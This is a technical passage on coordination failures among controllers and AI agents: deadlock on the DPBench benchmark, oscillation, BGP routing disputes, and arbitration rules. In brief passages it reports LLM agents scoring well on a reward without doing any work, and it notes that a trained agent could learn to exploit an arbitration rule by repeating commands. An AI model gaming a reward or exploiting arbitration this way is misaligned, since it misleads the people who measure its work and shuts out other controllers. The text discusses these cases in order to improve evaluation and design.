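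The ordering rule needed only an extra paragraph in the prompt. Even-numbered philosophers took the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left, so they could not all end up holding the fork on the same side and waiting for the other. Groups with this rule ate 0.733 meals per step, more than in any other test with five philosophers, but they also shared the meals less evenly than in any other test. With the prompt that stated no goal, nobody ate, which earned a perfect fairness score because every philosopher had the same number of meals.

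A larger group deadlocks less often because all ten philosophers must hold exactly one fork each at the same time. The random player's deadlock rate also fell, from 13.3% to zero. However, few operators could add five more controllers to a plant just to make deadlock less likely.

Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 also got stuck in sequential mode, but for a different reason. In its deadlocked episodes, Claude chose to wait in about 36% of its actions, compared with 11% for Gemini in the same mode. No philosopher held two forks, and none put a fork down before the 30 steps ran out. Hasan and BusiReddyGari count these episodes as deadlocks, though they note that there was no circular wait. An episode would have ended at once if every fork had been taken and nobody held two, so at least one fork must have been free. These agents resemble the controllers that wait for each other's consent, except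 that no rule required them to wait.

Groups with a deadlock rate of 0% in sequential mode can still be almost at a standstill. Gemini's groups ate 0.057 meals per step, or at most 1.7 meals per episode among five philosophers. Claude's groups averaged slightly more, 0.078, despite a deadlock rate of 60%. According to the paper, an episode also counts as a deadlock if time runs out before all the philosophers have eaten their target number of meals. Gemini's groups ate so little that this must have happened in most of their episodes, so the published rates do not fit the stated rule.

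### Whether the protocol or the model decides

Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude from *DPBench* that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines whether a model coordinates or deadlocks. They use "protocol" to mean the rules around the model, such as who acts when and what the prompt says. The Gemini results support only the part of this claim about the protocol. The same model's deadlock rate fell from 90% to zero when only the rules changed, so a high rate doesn't show that a model is incapable of coordinating.

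But the models also differed widely under the same rules, with deadlock rates from 25% to 90%. A follow-up, *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), compared seven model conditions under one protocol, with 30 episodes each. The five philosophers acted one at a time in a random order, for five rounds. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10% of episodes, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30%, GPT-5.4 in 53.3% and the small open model Qwen3-14B in 86.7%. A version of Qwen3-14B with extra training on the task reached 90%. These rates show that the choice of model matters, but not whether newer models have improved, because the rules differ from those of the earlier benchmark.

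Following a protocol also requires capability. A conventional program applies an ordering rule every time, while a language model may misread or ignore it. Gemini had no deadlocks in 20 episodes with the rule, but the confidence interval for the true rate extends to 16%. Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested the prompts and the extra message rounds only on Gemini, so it is unknown whether the other models would have followed the rule as reliably. The results support the narrower claim that a good protocol can prevent most deadlocks even with a model that otherwise deadlocks nearly every time.

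The follow-up also shows that an agent can avoid deadlock without getting anything done. Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in only 16.7% of episodes but ate no meals. It still scored 0.827, about the same as Grok 4.2, on a reward that gives 1 point for avoiding deadlock and at most 0.5 for eating. In a smaller experiment, a version of DeepSeek-R1 scored a perfect 1.0 because the software could not read any of its actions. The agents had in effect crashed, but this did not count as a deadlock because all the forks were still on the table. A test of agents on a shared system therefore has to measure completed work as well as deadlocks.

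### Prevention, avoidance and recovery

Engineers have three main strategies against deadlock, which Müller illustrates with robots in narrow warehouse aisles. The first is prevention, in which the designer makes every aisle one-way so that robots can never meet head-on. The second is avoidance, in which the aisles stay open in both directions but a traffic light admits one robot at a time. The third is to let deadlocks happen, detect them, and make one robot reverse. Some operators use none of these strategies and have a maintenance team restart the system, which can be reasonable if deadlocks are rare and harmless.

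Prevention is the easiest strategy to verify, but it reduces flexibility even when there is no danger of deadlock. In Müller's example, a robot coming from a given side can use only one of the three aisles.

Deadlock avoidance requires knowledge of future needs. Dijkstra's banker's algorithm grants a request only if every process could still finish in some order, even if each asks for its maximum. Suppose a plant has 10 units of cooling capacity. Job A has 4 units and may need 8, and job B has 2 and may need 7. The 4 free units are enough for A to finish and release all 8, after which B can finish. If B now asks for one more unit, the algorithm refuses, because granting it would leave 3 free units while each job might still need 4. Müller points out that real systems often cannot predict maximum requests and that processes come and go, so the method has limited practical use.

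A program can detect a deadlock by drawing an arrow from each controller to the resource it is waiting for, and from each resource to the controller that holds it. If there is only one of each resource, a closed loop means a deadlock. If there are several interchangeable units of a resource, a loop may not be a deadlock, because a controller outside it may release a unit. This program would miss the standoffs in *DPBench*, since an agent that chooses to wait has not requested anything. A time limit would catch them, but it would also interrupt agents that are merely slow.

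Recovery works only if some controller can undo what it has done, as a robot can by backing out of an aisle. Some actions, such as mixing two chemicals, can't be undone.

Müller tested whether robots could learn to handle deadlocks instead of following fixed rules. He trained them in grid simulations with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and IMPALA, which reward robots for reaching their goals and penalise collisions. He compared these with two conventional planners. Conflict-based search (CBS) computes collision-free paths for all the robots before they move, while MA-A*, a multi-robot version of a standard path search, makes decisions along the way. The table gives the share of 100 random tasks in which all four robots reached their goals:

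| Layout | MA-A* | CBS | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse blocks | 100% | 83% | 96% | 90% |
| Warehouse blocks with dead ends | 23% | 33% | 100% | 88% |
| Fishbone warehouse | 44% | 80% | 94% | 98% |
| Production hall | 34% | 77% | 97% | 93% |

Learning helped most where robots had little room to pass each other. In the open block layout, the simple planner MA-A* did best. CBS had only a minute to find its paths, so it might have solved some of the tasks it failed if it had had more time. When it succeeded, its routes were usually shorter, with a median of 28 steps in the layout with dead ends, compared with 38 for PPO.

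The learned behaviour did not transfer well to other layouts. After training only in the production hall, PPO succeeded in 34.3% of tasks, averaged over the four layouts. Adding the fishbone warehouse while keeping the total amount of training the same raised this to 57.9%. In the block layout, PPO trained with four robots coped well with up to eight, but it failed completely beyond 17, as CBS did beyond 13. Each policy comes from a single training run, so another run might give different figures. The success rate also doesn't separate deadlocks from other failures, such as a search that ran out of time.

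Learning may be worth the effort in a crowded building whose layout rarely changes. For two controllers that share a pump and a valve, a fixed order takes less effort, and designers can prove its effect.

### When standing still is dangerous

Some controllers learn to stand still because their designers made movement too risky. In another experiment, Müller trained vehicles on single-lane tracks in an industrial simulator. A vehicle lost 1 point for a collision and 0.01 points per second for each idle station. Many of the training settings produced vehicles that stayed put to avoid collisions and scored about −20. That equals the penalty for leaving two stations idle throughout a 1,000-second episode, or for 20 collisions. Even the best setting in the search reached only −16.9.

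In a warehouse, a standstill like this usually wastes only time. Elsewhere it can do harm, because the system may keep following the last command while its controllers are deadlocked. If the battery has 200 kWh left and is discharging at 100 kW when its two controllers deadlock, it can be empty in two hours, although neither controller decided to use up the reserve. Similarly, if a ventilation fan is running slowly when its controllers deadlock, carbon dioxide can keep rising.

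Agents have as long to break a deadlock as the system can go without a new command. Suppose a tank has room for another 6 cubic metres and gains half a cubic metre a minute, so it overflows after 12 minutes. If language-model agents need 30 seconds per reply, three rounds of messages and a decision take two minutes, which is soon enough. If the tank gains 6 cubic metres a minute, it overflows after one minute, before the agents finish their third round. The system then needs a rule that works without negotiation, or a safe state, such as a closed inlet valve, that it enters automatically when commands stop.

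## Oscillation, when controllers keep undoing each other

An oscillation is a recurring cycle of commands or states. Conflicting controllers can cause one by repeatedly reversing each other's commands. The cycle continues because each reversal gives the other controller a new reason to act, unlike a deadlock, which lasts because every controller is waiting.

Oscillation overlaps with livelock. The two storage machines in Müller's example, which keep reaching for the same shelf and backing away, are in both states. But a livelock doesn't have to repeat. Two agents that keep exchanging proposals and never agree are in livelock even if every proposal is new. An oscillation can also be useful. A simple thermostat turns the heating on at 20.5 degrees and off at 21.5, and this cycle keeps the room close to 21.

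Turn-taking is harmless for a similar reason. A traffic light alternates between two roads, but the cars that have crossed don't go back when the other road gets its turn. An engineer can tell turn-taking from harmful oscillation by checking whether finished work builds up from one cycle to the next.

A single controller can also oscillate if it reacts too strongly to each error and keeps overshooting its setpoint. To check for this, an engineer can briefly switch off one of the controllers when this is safe. If the cycle continues, that controller was not causing it, and the one still running may be oscillating on its own.

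### The battery under last write wins

Under a last-write-wins rule, the shared battery switches between discharging and charging every five seconds. About 0.14 kWh flows one way in each interval and back in the next, so the average power is zero and neither controller achieves its goal.

No power level would end this cycle. At +100 kW the reserve controller has a reason to change the power, at −100 kW the cost controller does, and at any level in between both do.

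A monitor can miss the oscillation even if it takes frequent readings. Suppose it reads the power every 10 seconds, at 2, 12 and 22 seconds. Each reading falls within the cost controller's turn, so the monitor records a steady discharge at 100 kW. If it starts three seconds later, at or just after the switch, it records a steady charge. Readings at irregular intervals would reveal both levels.

### Two actuators that work against each other

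Controllers with separate actuators can undo each other without any visible cycle. Suppose two controllers act on the same quantity y, which is the sum of their effects, so y = u₁ + u₂. They have setpoints r₁ and r₂, and each changes its own command at a rate proportional to its error, with the same gain k:

du₁/dt = k(r₁ − y)

du₂/dt = k(r₂ − y)

Adding the two equations gives the rate at which y changes:

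dy/dt = k(r₁ + r₂ − 2y)

This is zero only when y = (r₁ + r₂)/2, so y settles at the mean of the setpoints. With that value in the original equations, the commands still change:

du₁/dt = k(r₁ − r₂)/2

du₂/dt = −k(r₁ − r₂)/2

One command keeps rising while the other falls at the same rate, so their sum stays constant and the drift does not show up in y.

For example, a heater has a setpoint of 23 degrees and a cooler in the same room has a setpoint of 20. The room would be at 21.5 degrees with both switched off, and k is 0.1 per minute. The heater's and cooler's effects each grow by 0.15 degrees every minute. After an hour, the heater is adding 9 degrees and the cooler is removing 9, so the room is still at 21.5.

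The drift ends when an actuator reaches its limit. If the heater can add at most 9 degrees but the cooler can remove 12, the cooler increases its output until it removes 10.5 and the room reaches 20 degrees. The room then stays at the cooling controller's setpoint because the cooler is more powerful, while the heater runs at full power indefinitely.

Two controllers with the same setpoint also drift apart if their sensors disagree. A sensor that reads 0.3 degrees too high has the same effect as a setpoint 0.3 degrees lower. With that error, the drift in this room would be a tenth as fast, but the heater and the cooler would still reach 9 degrees each, wasting energy as before, after 10 hours instead of one.

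### Heating against cooling in buildings

Cooling units in data centres have worked against each other in this way. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Humidity Control in Data Centers* (2017) reports that it was not uncommon for one unit to remove moisture from the air while another added it. Humidifiers often used steam boilers or infrared heaters, which added heat that the cooling system then had to remove. The operator therefore paid to add moisture, to remove it and to provide the extra cooling.

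The units can disagree even if the air contains the same amount of water everywhere. The US energy-efficiency programme ENERGY STAR notes in *Make Humidification Adjustments* that relative humidity varies with temperature while the dew point stays the same. Air with a dew point of 10°C has a relative humidity of about 53% at 20°C and 29% at 30°C. If two units are both set to 40%, the one in the cooler part of the room removes moisture while the one in the warmer part adds it.

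ENERGY STAR calls this "CRAC fighting", after the abbreviation for computer room air conditioners. It recommends turning off the humidity functions in some units, for instance leaving them on in only two units far apart. ENERGY STAR's *Use Sensors and Controls to Match Cooling and Airflow to IT Loads* instead describes a central control system that coordinates all the units.

Heating and cooling in offices can also work against each other. EDSL, which sells building-simulation software, found substantial simultaneous heating and cooling in the logged data of one office building. One of the two main causes it identified was that the controls were too simple for the very exacting temperature settings. Operators can cause the conflict too. ACHR News' *Control Freak* describes an air-handling unit with separate setpoints for its heating and cooling valves, and warns that letting an operator adjust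 both can waste energy.

### Two xApps and three phones

Sultana and colleagues observed an oscillation between two xApps on a real radio link. Their testbed had one cell and three Samsung phones. They divided the cell's capacity into two slices, slice A for priority users and slice B for everyone else. A base station allocates capacity in units called radio blocks, and every 10 seconds each xApp calculated what share of these blocks each slice should get.

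The equal-split xApp always gave each slice the same share. The priority xApp gave slice A a share of

½ · (U_A/U + 1/S),

where U_A is the number of phones in slice A, U is the number of phones in the cell and S is the number of slices. With one phone in each slice, this is ½ · (1/2 + 1/2), or 50%. The two xApps therefore sent the same values and had no conflict.

After a minute, a third phone joined slice A. The priority xApp now calculated ½ · (2/3 + 1/2), or 58.3%, while the equal-split xApp still calculated 50%. Neither program had changed, but from then on they kept overwriting each other's values.

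The researchers did ten runs like this and ten with a component that detected the conflict and always rejected the equal-split xApp's command. They left out the first minute after the third phone joined, then calculated how much each phone's download speed varied:

| | Without conflict handling | With conflict handling |
|---|---|---|
| Average standard deviation | 2.964 Mbps | 0.649 Mbps |
| Range across the ten runs | 2.181–4.875 Mbps | 0.109–1.509 Mbps |
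| Average download speed | 14.163 Mbps | 15.053 Mbps |

Handling the conflict reduced the average standard deviation by 78%. Even the least steady run with handling was steadier than the steadiest run without it. Despite the small number of runs, this is strong evidence that handling the conflict improves steadiness in this setup. The evidence that it also raises the average speed is weak, because the 0.9 Mbps difference is small compared with the variation between runs of the same kind.

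The swings were also larger than expected from the formulas. If download speed were proportional to a slice's share of the blocks, switching between the two xApps' values would produce a standard deviation of at most about 9% of the mean. Without conflict handling, the measured standard deviation was about 21% of the mean. Frequent reconfiguration of the base station might have disturbed the connection in other ways, but the experiment didn't isolate such effects.

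The test covers one cell, one direct conflict and two xApps that the researchers wrote themselves. It also gives little evidence about which xApp should win, because steady speeds show that the oscillation has ended, not that the network is serving its users well. Rejecting the priority xApp's commands instead, or uninstalling either xApp, would presumably have kept the shares just as steady.

### Preferences with no stable outcome

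The two xApps oscillated because they set the same parameter to different values. Controllers that set different parameters can also oscillate if each one's best choice depends on what the others do. Researchers worked out the theory of these cycles for internet routing.

The internet consists of many separately run networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell each other which routes they can offer. Each network's operator ranks the available routes and can prefer a longer one, for instance because it is cheaper. The networks' choices depend on one another, as they would if the networks were controllers sharing a single machine.

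*The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing* (Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong, 2002) reduces this to a mathematical problem. Each network has a ranked list of acceptable paths to the same destination, and can use a path through a neighbour only if the neighbour is using the rest of that path. An outcome is stable if every network has the best path that its neighbours' choices allow. The stable paths problem is to find such an outcome.

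Suppose networks 1 and 2 can both reach the destination directly, but each would rather go through the other. There are two stable outcomes. In one, network 1 goes direct and network 2 goes through it, and in the other they swap roles. Griffin and Wilfong (1999), in *An Analysis of BGP Convergence Properties*, show that the networks can still oscillate if they always act at the same moment:

1. Both networks start with the direct route.
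2. Each sees that the other is going direct, so both switch to the route through the other.
3. Each now sees that the other's route leads back to itself, so both return to the direct route.

If either network acts alone even once, the cycle ends. For example, if only network 1 switches in step 2, it gets the route it prefers, and network 2 has no better option than the direct route. Griffin and Wilfong therefore consider this oscillation unlikely to last in practice.

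With three networks, there may be no stable outcome at all. Suppose network 1 prefers to go through network 3, network 2 through network 1, and network 3 through network 2. In each case, the network wants this route only if the neighbour goes direct, and otherwise it goes direct itself. Even if they act one at a time, they never settle:

| Step | Network that changes | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
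|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | direct | direct | direct |
| 1 | 1 | through 3 | direct | direct |
| 2 | 3 | through 3 | direct | through 2 |
| 3 | 1 | direct | direct | through 2 |
| 4 | 2 | direct | through 1 | through 2 |
| 5 | 3 | direct | through 1 | direct |
| 6 | 1 | through 3 | through 1 | direct |
| 7 | 2 | through 3 | direct | direct |

Step 7 gives the same routes as step 1, so the cycle starts again. Changing the order of moves would not produce a stable outcome. In a stable outcome, each network would go direct exactly when the neighbour it prefers does not. Direct and indirect routes would then have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with three networks.

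The same thing could happen with three pumps in one plant. Suppose each pump has its own controller, and pump A runs exactly when C is off, B runs exactly when A is off, and C runs exactly when B is off. Each rule makes sense on its own, and any two are compatible, but no combination of on and off satisfies all three.

### Why it is hard to tell in advance

An outcome is stable if no controller would change its choice, which an engineer can check quickly. Finding out whether a stable outcome exists can take much longer, because the number of possible outcomes grows so fast with the number of controllers. Griffin and colleagues prove that this question is NP-complete for the stable paths problem, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

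Their proof uses the two small examples as building blocks. A pair of networks that prefer each other has two stable outcomes, so it can act as a true-or-false switch. The proof then adds groups of networks that settle only if certain switches are in the right position. The whole network has a stable outcome only if some combination of positions lets every group settle. With 30 switches, there are more than a billion combinations. The proof concerns the worst case, so many real networks may be much easier to check.

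Controllers may not reach a stable outcome even when one exists. *Policy Disputes in Path-Vector Protocols*, by Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong, describes four networks with exactly one stable outcome that can still oscillate, depending on the order in which they act.

A system that has always been stable can also start to oscillate after a failure. In an example by Griffin and Wilfong, three networks reach a popular website through a fourth, which has a fast connection. Each of the three also has a neighbour it prefers as a backup route. One of these preferences is out of date, but this does no harm while nobody needs a backup. When the fast connection fails, the three backup preferences form the ring that never settles. A test with every link working would not have revealed the problem.

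Operators of separate networks may also keep their preferences private, and then nobody has the information needed for a check. The same is true of controllers from separate suppliers.

It is less clear how often conflicting preferences cause endless oscillation in practice. In 1999, Griffin and Wilfong knew of no case on the internet, and in 2002 Griffin and colleagues still could not say whether such conflicts had caused any of the observed instability. The router maker Cisco reported a persistent oscillation in some customers' networks, but it arose among routers inside a single network.

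### A common measure rules out cycles

Oscillation is impossible if every change raises one common measure, called a potential function. A cycle would return the system to an earlier state, where the measure was lower, but the measure never falls. If the system has a finite number of states, the changes must eventually stop.

For the two networks that each prefer to route through the other, the measure can be the number of networks that have their preferred route. When both use their direct routes, it is 0. If one switches, it rises to 1 and no further change is possible. But if both switch at once, neither gets a working route and the measure stays at 0. The condition therefore has to hold for the combined effect of simultaneous changes as well as for each change on its own.

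With three networks, this measure fails even when they act one at a time. In step 2 of the table, network 3 gains its preferred route, but network 1 loses its own because network 3 no longer goes direct, so the total stays at 1. No other measure would work either, because the networks return to an earlier state.

Griffin and colleagues prove a related result for routes. Suppose every link has a positive cost and no network ever prefers a more expensive path to a cheaper one. The networks then always settle on a single stable outcome, and they still do so after any links fail. The ring of three networks cannot meet this condition. If c₁₃ is the cost of the link from network 1 to network 3, and c₁₀ is the cost of network 1's direct link, its preferences require

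c₁₃ + c₃₀ ≤ c₁₀.

Likewise, c₂₁ + c₁₀ ≤ c₂₀ for network 2 and c₃₂ + c₂₀ ≤ c₃₀ for network 3. Adding all three inequalities and cancelling the direct-link costs leaves c₁₃ + c₂₁ + c₃₂ ≤ 0, which is impossible if every cost is positive.

Common costs are sufficient for routes to settle but not necessary, since Griffin and colleagues describe preferences under which routes always settle although no positive costs fit them. Their more general condition is that there is no "dispute wheel", a ring of networks in which each one ranks the route through the next at least as high as its own.

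Under this result, each network can still refuse any path for its own reasons, as long as it ranks the remaining paths by the common cost. Controllers of a shared system could follow a similar rule, where each may rule out options but must rank the rest by a shared cost. Too many refusals could still leave a controller with no options.

For the battery, the common measure could be money. Suppose a kilowatt-hour sells for 40 cents in the evening and is worth 30 cents as a reserve. Discharging improves the measure by 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the reserve controller is not allowed to reverse it. If a storm warning raises the value of the reserve to 60 cents, the reserve controller is allowed to switch the battery to charging, and the cost controller is not allowed to switch it back. This ends the cycle, but somebody has to decide what the reserve is worth. Reiman and Mukherjee raised this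 problem for objectives with no common unit.

### Hold times, dead bands, time scales and random delays

Engineers often try to calm an oscillation without resolving the conflict behind it. Whether this works depends on the cause.

A minimum hold time makes a controller keep each command for a set period before changing it. If the battery must hold each command for 15 minutes, it reverses four times an hour instead of 720. This reduces wear, but the battery still discharges and recharges 50 kWh every hour, so the energy losses remain. Its stored energy also swings by 25 kWh instead of 0.14 kWh, and it may have to wait up to 15 minutes before it can respond to an emergency.

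Internet routers have used a similar method called route flap damping, which temporarily suppresses routes that change too often. Griffin and Wilfong object that damping only makes an oscillation run in "slow motion". It also doesn't show administrators whether the cause is conflicting preferences or a faulty router, since both make routes appear and disappear.

A dead band is a range in which a controller takes no action. Suppose the heater and cooler controllers each ignore errors of up to b degrees. Both can be inactive at the same temperature only if their setpoints are at most 2b apart. With setpoints of 20 and 23 degrees, b must be at least 1.5. For two sensors that differ by 0.3 degrees, a b of 0.15 is enough. Dead bands therefore work well for small disagreements between sensors, but they help little with the battery, whose controllers have power targets 200 kW apart.

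Washington State's energy code, part of the Washington Administrative Code, requires a dead band of at least 5 degrees Fahrenheit (2.8 degrees Celsius) in which heating and cooling are off or at a minimum, except in rooms that need precise temperatures. Where heating and cooling have separate thermostats, the code also requires a switch, a mechanical stop or software to keep the heating setpoint from exceeding the cooling setpoint. This would prohibit the setpoints of 23 and 20 in the example. National Research Council Canada's *Sentence 5.2.8.6.(3)* explains a Canadian requirement with the same purpose. Even so, SFTool, a US government guide to sustainable buildings, says that heating and cooling systems commonly run with little or no dead band.

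Separating time scales means making one controller much slower than the other. This works well when the slow controller chooses the setpoint for the fast one, because the fast loop can settle before its setpoint changes again. It doesn't resolve a conflict between two controllers with setpoints of their own. If the heater's controller has gain k₁ and the cooler's has gain k₂, the room settles at

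(k₁r₁ + k₂r₂)/(k₁ + k₂),

and each command drifts at a rate of k₁k₂(r₁ − r₂)/(k₁ + k₂). Suppose the heater's gain stays at 0.1 per minute while the cooler's falls to 0.001. The room then settles at 22.97 degrees, almost exactly what the heater's controller is set to. But the heater and cooler still work against each other more and more, and after about two days they reach the 9 degrees that took an hour before. The slower drift makes the conflict harder to notice.

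A random delay helps when an oscillation depends on controllers acting at the same moment. Suppose that the two networks that prefer each other each have a 50% chance of acting in each round. There is then a 50% chance that exactly one of them acts, which ends the cycle. The chance that they are still oscillating after 10 rounds is about one in a thousand. With the ring of three networks, a random delay changes only the order of the moves, because no stable outcome exists. A random delay doesn't help with the battery either, because it only makes the length of each controller's turn random.

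Differences in timing can prolong the changes even in a system that is certain to settle. *There's something about MRAI* examines the timers that limit how often a network announces new routes. If a round lasts until every network has acted at least once, and there is no dispute wheel, the number of rounds needed to settle grows at most in proportion to the number of networks. The number of route changes can still grow exponentially, because fast networks can change their routes many times in a single round if another network is slow to act.

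Another approach is to let controllers compromise. *On the Stable Paths Problem* (2010) shows that a fractional version of the problem, which allows partial choices of path, always has a solution. However, controllers acting separately may not find this stable mixture. The approach also doesn't help with equipment that can only be on or off.

Griffin and colleagues describe a protocol that addresses the cause more directly. Each route announcement carries a history of the changes that led to it. If conflicting preferences are causing an oscillation, the history eventually contains a cycle, which identifies the networks involved. The protocol can then suppress the routes in that cycle to stop the oscillation.

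A shared system could keep a similar record by storing each new command along with the command it replaced and the controller that sent each one. For the battery, a few entries would show that the cost controller and the reserve controller repeatedly replace each other's commands. The record could also reveal AI agents that keep redeploying over each other's work, if each agent has its own identity in the log.

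## Arbitration by choosing one decision

The arbiter is the component, agent or person that performs arbitration. Some arbiters merge the commands into a new one, but the simplest choose one command and drop the rest. The result is then at least a command that one of the controllers intended.

### Four tests of an arbitration rule

A good arbitration rule passes four tests:

- **It always gives an answer.** For every combination of commands that the controllers can send, the rule produces exactly one command, which may be to do nothing.
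- **The answer comes in time.** The arbiter decides before the system needs its next command.
- **The answer is safe.** The chosen command keeps the system within its limits, even if one of the controllers is wrong.
- **No controller can exploit it.** A controller can't get its way more often by changing how it asks, for instance by repeating a command or overstating its urgency.

Last write wins passes the first two tests easily. It fails the third because nothing checks the latest command, and the fourth because the controller that sends commands most often stays in charge. An agent can exploit a rule without intending to cheat. If its developers reward it for reaching its goal, and repeated commands help it do so, training can teach it to repeat them.

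### Fixed priority

Under fixed priority, the designer ranks the controllers in advance, and the arbiter carries out the command from the highest-ranked controller that has sent one. Sultana and colleagues used this rule by always rejecting the equal-split xApp's command.

In robotics, the idea goes back to *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986). The lowest layer of the control system keeps the robot from touching objects, the next makes it wander, and the one above makes it head for distant places that look reachable. Engineers build and debug the lowest layer first and then never alter it. Each higher layer can replace signals inside the layers below with its own, while the lower layers keep running as usual.

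This design handles delays well. If a higher layer is late, nothing replaces the lower layer's command, so the robot does something simpler but still sensible. The design offers less protection against a higher layer that is on time but wrong, because its signal can replace a correct one from below. Brooks defines each level of ability to include all the earlier ones, so a robot that explores should still avoid obstacles. But the override doesn't enforce this, so it depends on how well engineers build each new layer.

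Suppose the shared battery can store 400 kWh and is full at six in the evening. If the cost controller ranks first, it sells all the stored energy by ten o'clock and leaves nothing for an outage. If the reserve controller ranks first, it commands 0 kW to keep the battery full, and the cost controller never sells anything. A controller can shut out those ranked below it for as long as it keeps sending commands.

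One remedy is to let the reserve controller send commands only when the battery holds less than 200 kWh. The cost controller can then sell 200 kWh by eight o'clock. But as soon as the stored energy falls below 200 kWh, the reserve controller starts charging, and as soon as it rises above that level, the cost controller starts discharging again, so the stored energy oscillates slightly around 200 kWh.

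It also matters whether the losing controller is notified. *Autonomous Agents Coordination* (Dovier, Formisano and Pontelli, 2018) describes a programming language for agents in which each agent has a priority number, with 0 as the highest. In one example, three agents try to give the same variable different values. The arbiter drops the command of the lowest-ranked agent, which receives a failure notice and tries again three steps later. The other two agents have equal priority, so the ranking alone cannot settle the conflict between them. With such notices, the cost controller's log would show a long series of failures instead of orders that the battery had apparently accepted.

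A ranking doesn't show which controller is right. Suppose the reserve controller ranks first and its energy gauge sticks at 150 kWh. It keeps commanding a charge even when the battery is full, and the cost controller, which has the correct reading, can't overrule it. A designer can make the ranking depend on circumstances. Brooks gives the example of a robot that inspects railway tracks and gives higher priority to getting off them when it hears a train. But the system then has to detect those circumstances, and it can get them wrong too.

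### Priorities that form a circle

Priorities can also conflict if people set them pair by pair. Suppose the battery has a third controller, which protects it from overheating and now commands 0 kW. The grid operator ranks reserve above cost because outages matter more than revenue. The battery's maker ranks protection above reserve because the warranty forbids charging a hot battery. Under a sales contract, cost ranks above protection because the owner has promised to deliver energy. Each rule is reasonable, but together they form a circle, so no controller ranks highest.

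If the arbiter compares two commands and then compares the winner with the third, the result depends on where it starts:

| First comparison | Winner | Compared next with | Final command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and reserve | Reserve | Protection | 0 kW, from protection |
| Reserve and protection | Protection | Cost | +100 kW, from cost |
| Protection and cost | Cost | Reserve | −100 kW, from reserve |

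Whoever sets the order of comparison therefore chooses the winner. If the arbiter instead keeps comparing until no controller outranks the current winner, it never stops.

The risk of circular rules grows with the number of controllers. Three controllers can have eight possible sets of pairwise rules, two of which are circular. Five controllers can have 1,024, of which 904 contain a circle. Real rules are not random, so these proportions don't estimate how often circles occur in practice. A single numbered list, like the one Dovier and colleagues use, cannot contain a circle, although it can contain ties.

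### Veto

Like the supervisors on the production line, a controller with a veto can only forbid commands. If the reserve controller may forbid any discharge that would take the battery below 200 kWh, the cost controller sells 200 kWh by eight o'clock and the battery then stops discharging. The battery doesn't start switching between discharging and charging, because the reserve controller cannot order a charge. For the same reason, another controller has to refill the battery after an outage.

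Vetoes can leave the arbiter with no permitted command. Suppose one controller of a tank forbids opening the outlet and another forbids closing the inlet. If the inlet is open and the outlet is closed, the tank keeps filling, and the arbiter cannot issue either command that would stop it. A veto is therefore safe only if the system can stay as it is without harm, or has a safe state that no controller can veto.

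A veto is also easy to abuse when the agent that holds it loses nothing by using it. The reserve controller, for example, could forbid every sale, however full the battery is. The arbiter can prevent this by accepting a veto only under a condition that it can check for itself, such as stored energy below 200 kWh.

### Time slots

Time slots give each controller sole control for a set period. If the cost controller has the battery from 6 to 8 p.m. and the reserve controller has it from 8 to 10 p.m., the cost controller sells 200 kWh and the reserve controller then recharges the battery by the same amount. Both controllers get a turn, and neither can gain time by sending more commands.

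However, a controller may need the battery outside its slot. If a storm warning arrives at ten past six, the reserve controller has to wait almost two hours. Shorter slots reduce the wait, but with five-second slots the battery again reverses 720 times an hour. Slots also don't limit the state in which a controller leaves the system. With a four-hour slot, the cost controller could hand over an empty battery.

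Cinemre and colleagues tested a scheduler that assigns the slots according to conditions. In their Python simulation of a mobile network with four radio units and 16 users, one xApp set transmission power and another assigned radio blocks to users. The two were trained separately to maximise the total data rate. Without coordination, they could give power to a block that had no user, or many blocks to a user with little power. Performance fell by 5% with light traffic and slow users, and by 16% with heavy traffic and fast users.

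The scheduler was itself a learned program. Once a second, it activated one xApp or both, based on the users' average speed and the amount of traffic. When it switched an xApp off, that xApp's last command stayed in force. The scheduler gave better results than running both xApps without coordination, but worse than using only one.

The researchers then added two simple programs, which divided power and blocks equally, and had the scheduler choose one program for power and one for blocks. This achieved the highest data rate of all, probably because each xApp had learned its behaviour while the other resource was divided equally. The simple programs restored those conditions, whereas an old command from an inactive xApp did not. A scheduler therefore has to decide which controllers are active and what happens to the settings of inactive ones.

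### Choice by predicted outcome

An arbiter can also predict the result of each command and choose the command with the best one. If, as before, a kilowatt-hour from the battery sells for 40 cents and is worth 30 cents in reserve, the arbiter chooses the discharge command.

The predictions only have to rank the commands correctly. The arbiter still makes the right choice if the reserve is really worth 39 cents, but not if it is worth 41. The predictions should not come from the controllers, because each could win by exaggerating the benefits of its own command.

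*Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* examines what happens when the predictions become unreliable. One xApp asks for a transmission power of 0.01 watts to save energy, and another asks for about 40 watts to improve coverage and data rates. A digital twin, meaning a simulated copy of the network, predicts a score for 21 power levels from one request to the other:

U = T − w·P

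Here T is the total data rate in megabits per second, P is the power in watts, and w is the weight the operator puts on saving energy. The arbiter picks a level by its predicted result instead of averaging the two requests. The level can fall between the requests, so this is not strictly a choice of one command.

After each step, the arbiter compares the prediction with the measured score and updates a running average of the error:

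new average = 0.7 × old average + 0.3 × latest error

The arbiter follows the twin while the average is below 1. Otherwise, it returns to the power level with the best measured score so far. If the twin starts out accurate and then has a constant error of 2, the average reaches this limit after two steps. With an error of 1.1, the average takes seven steps to reach the limit, and with an error of 1 or less, it never reaches it.

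*Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* reports tests with seven cells, 42 phones and 20 random layouts. The researchers gave the twin wrong values for the power of neighbouring cells, with errors of up to 10 decibels. They then measured how far each rule fell short of the best possible score, on a scale where 0 is the best power level and 1 is the worst:

| Rule | Average shortfall |
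|---|---|
| Follow the twin only while it is accurate | 0.017 |
| Always obey the energy-saving xApp | 0.046 |
| Always use the midpoint | 0.053 |
| Always follow the twin | 0.159 |
| Always obey the coverage xApp | 0.665 |

Always following the twin did worse than a fixed priority for the energy saver, which needs no predictions. With a low weight on energy and the largest error, the score fell short by 11.19 points without the arbiter's check on the twin and by 0.55 points with it.

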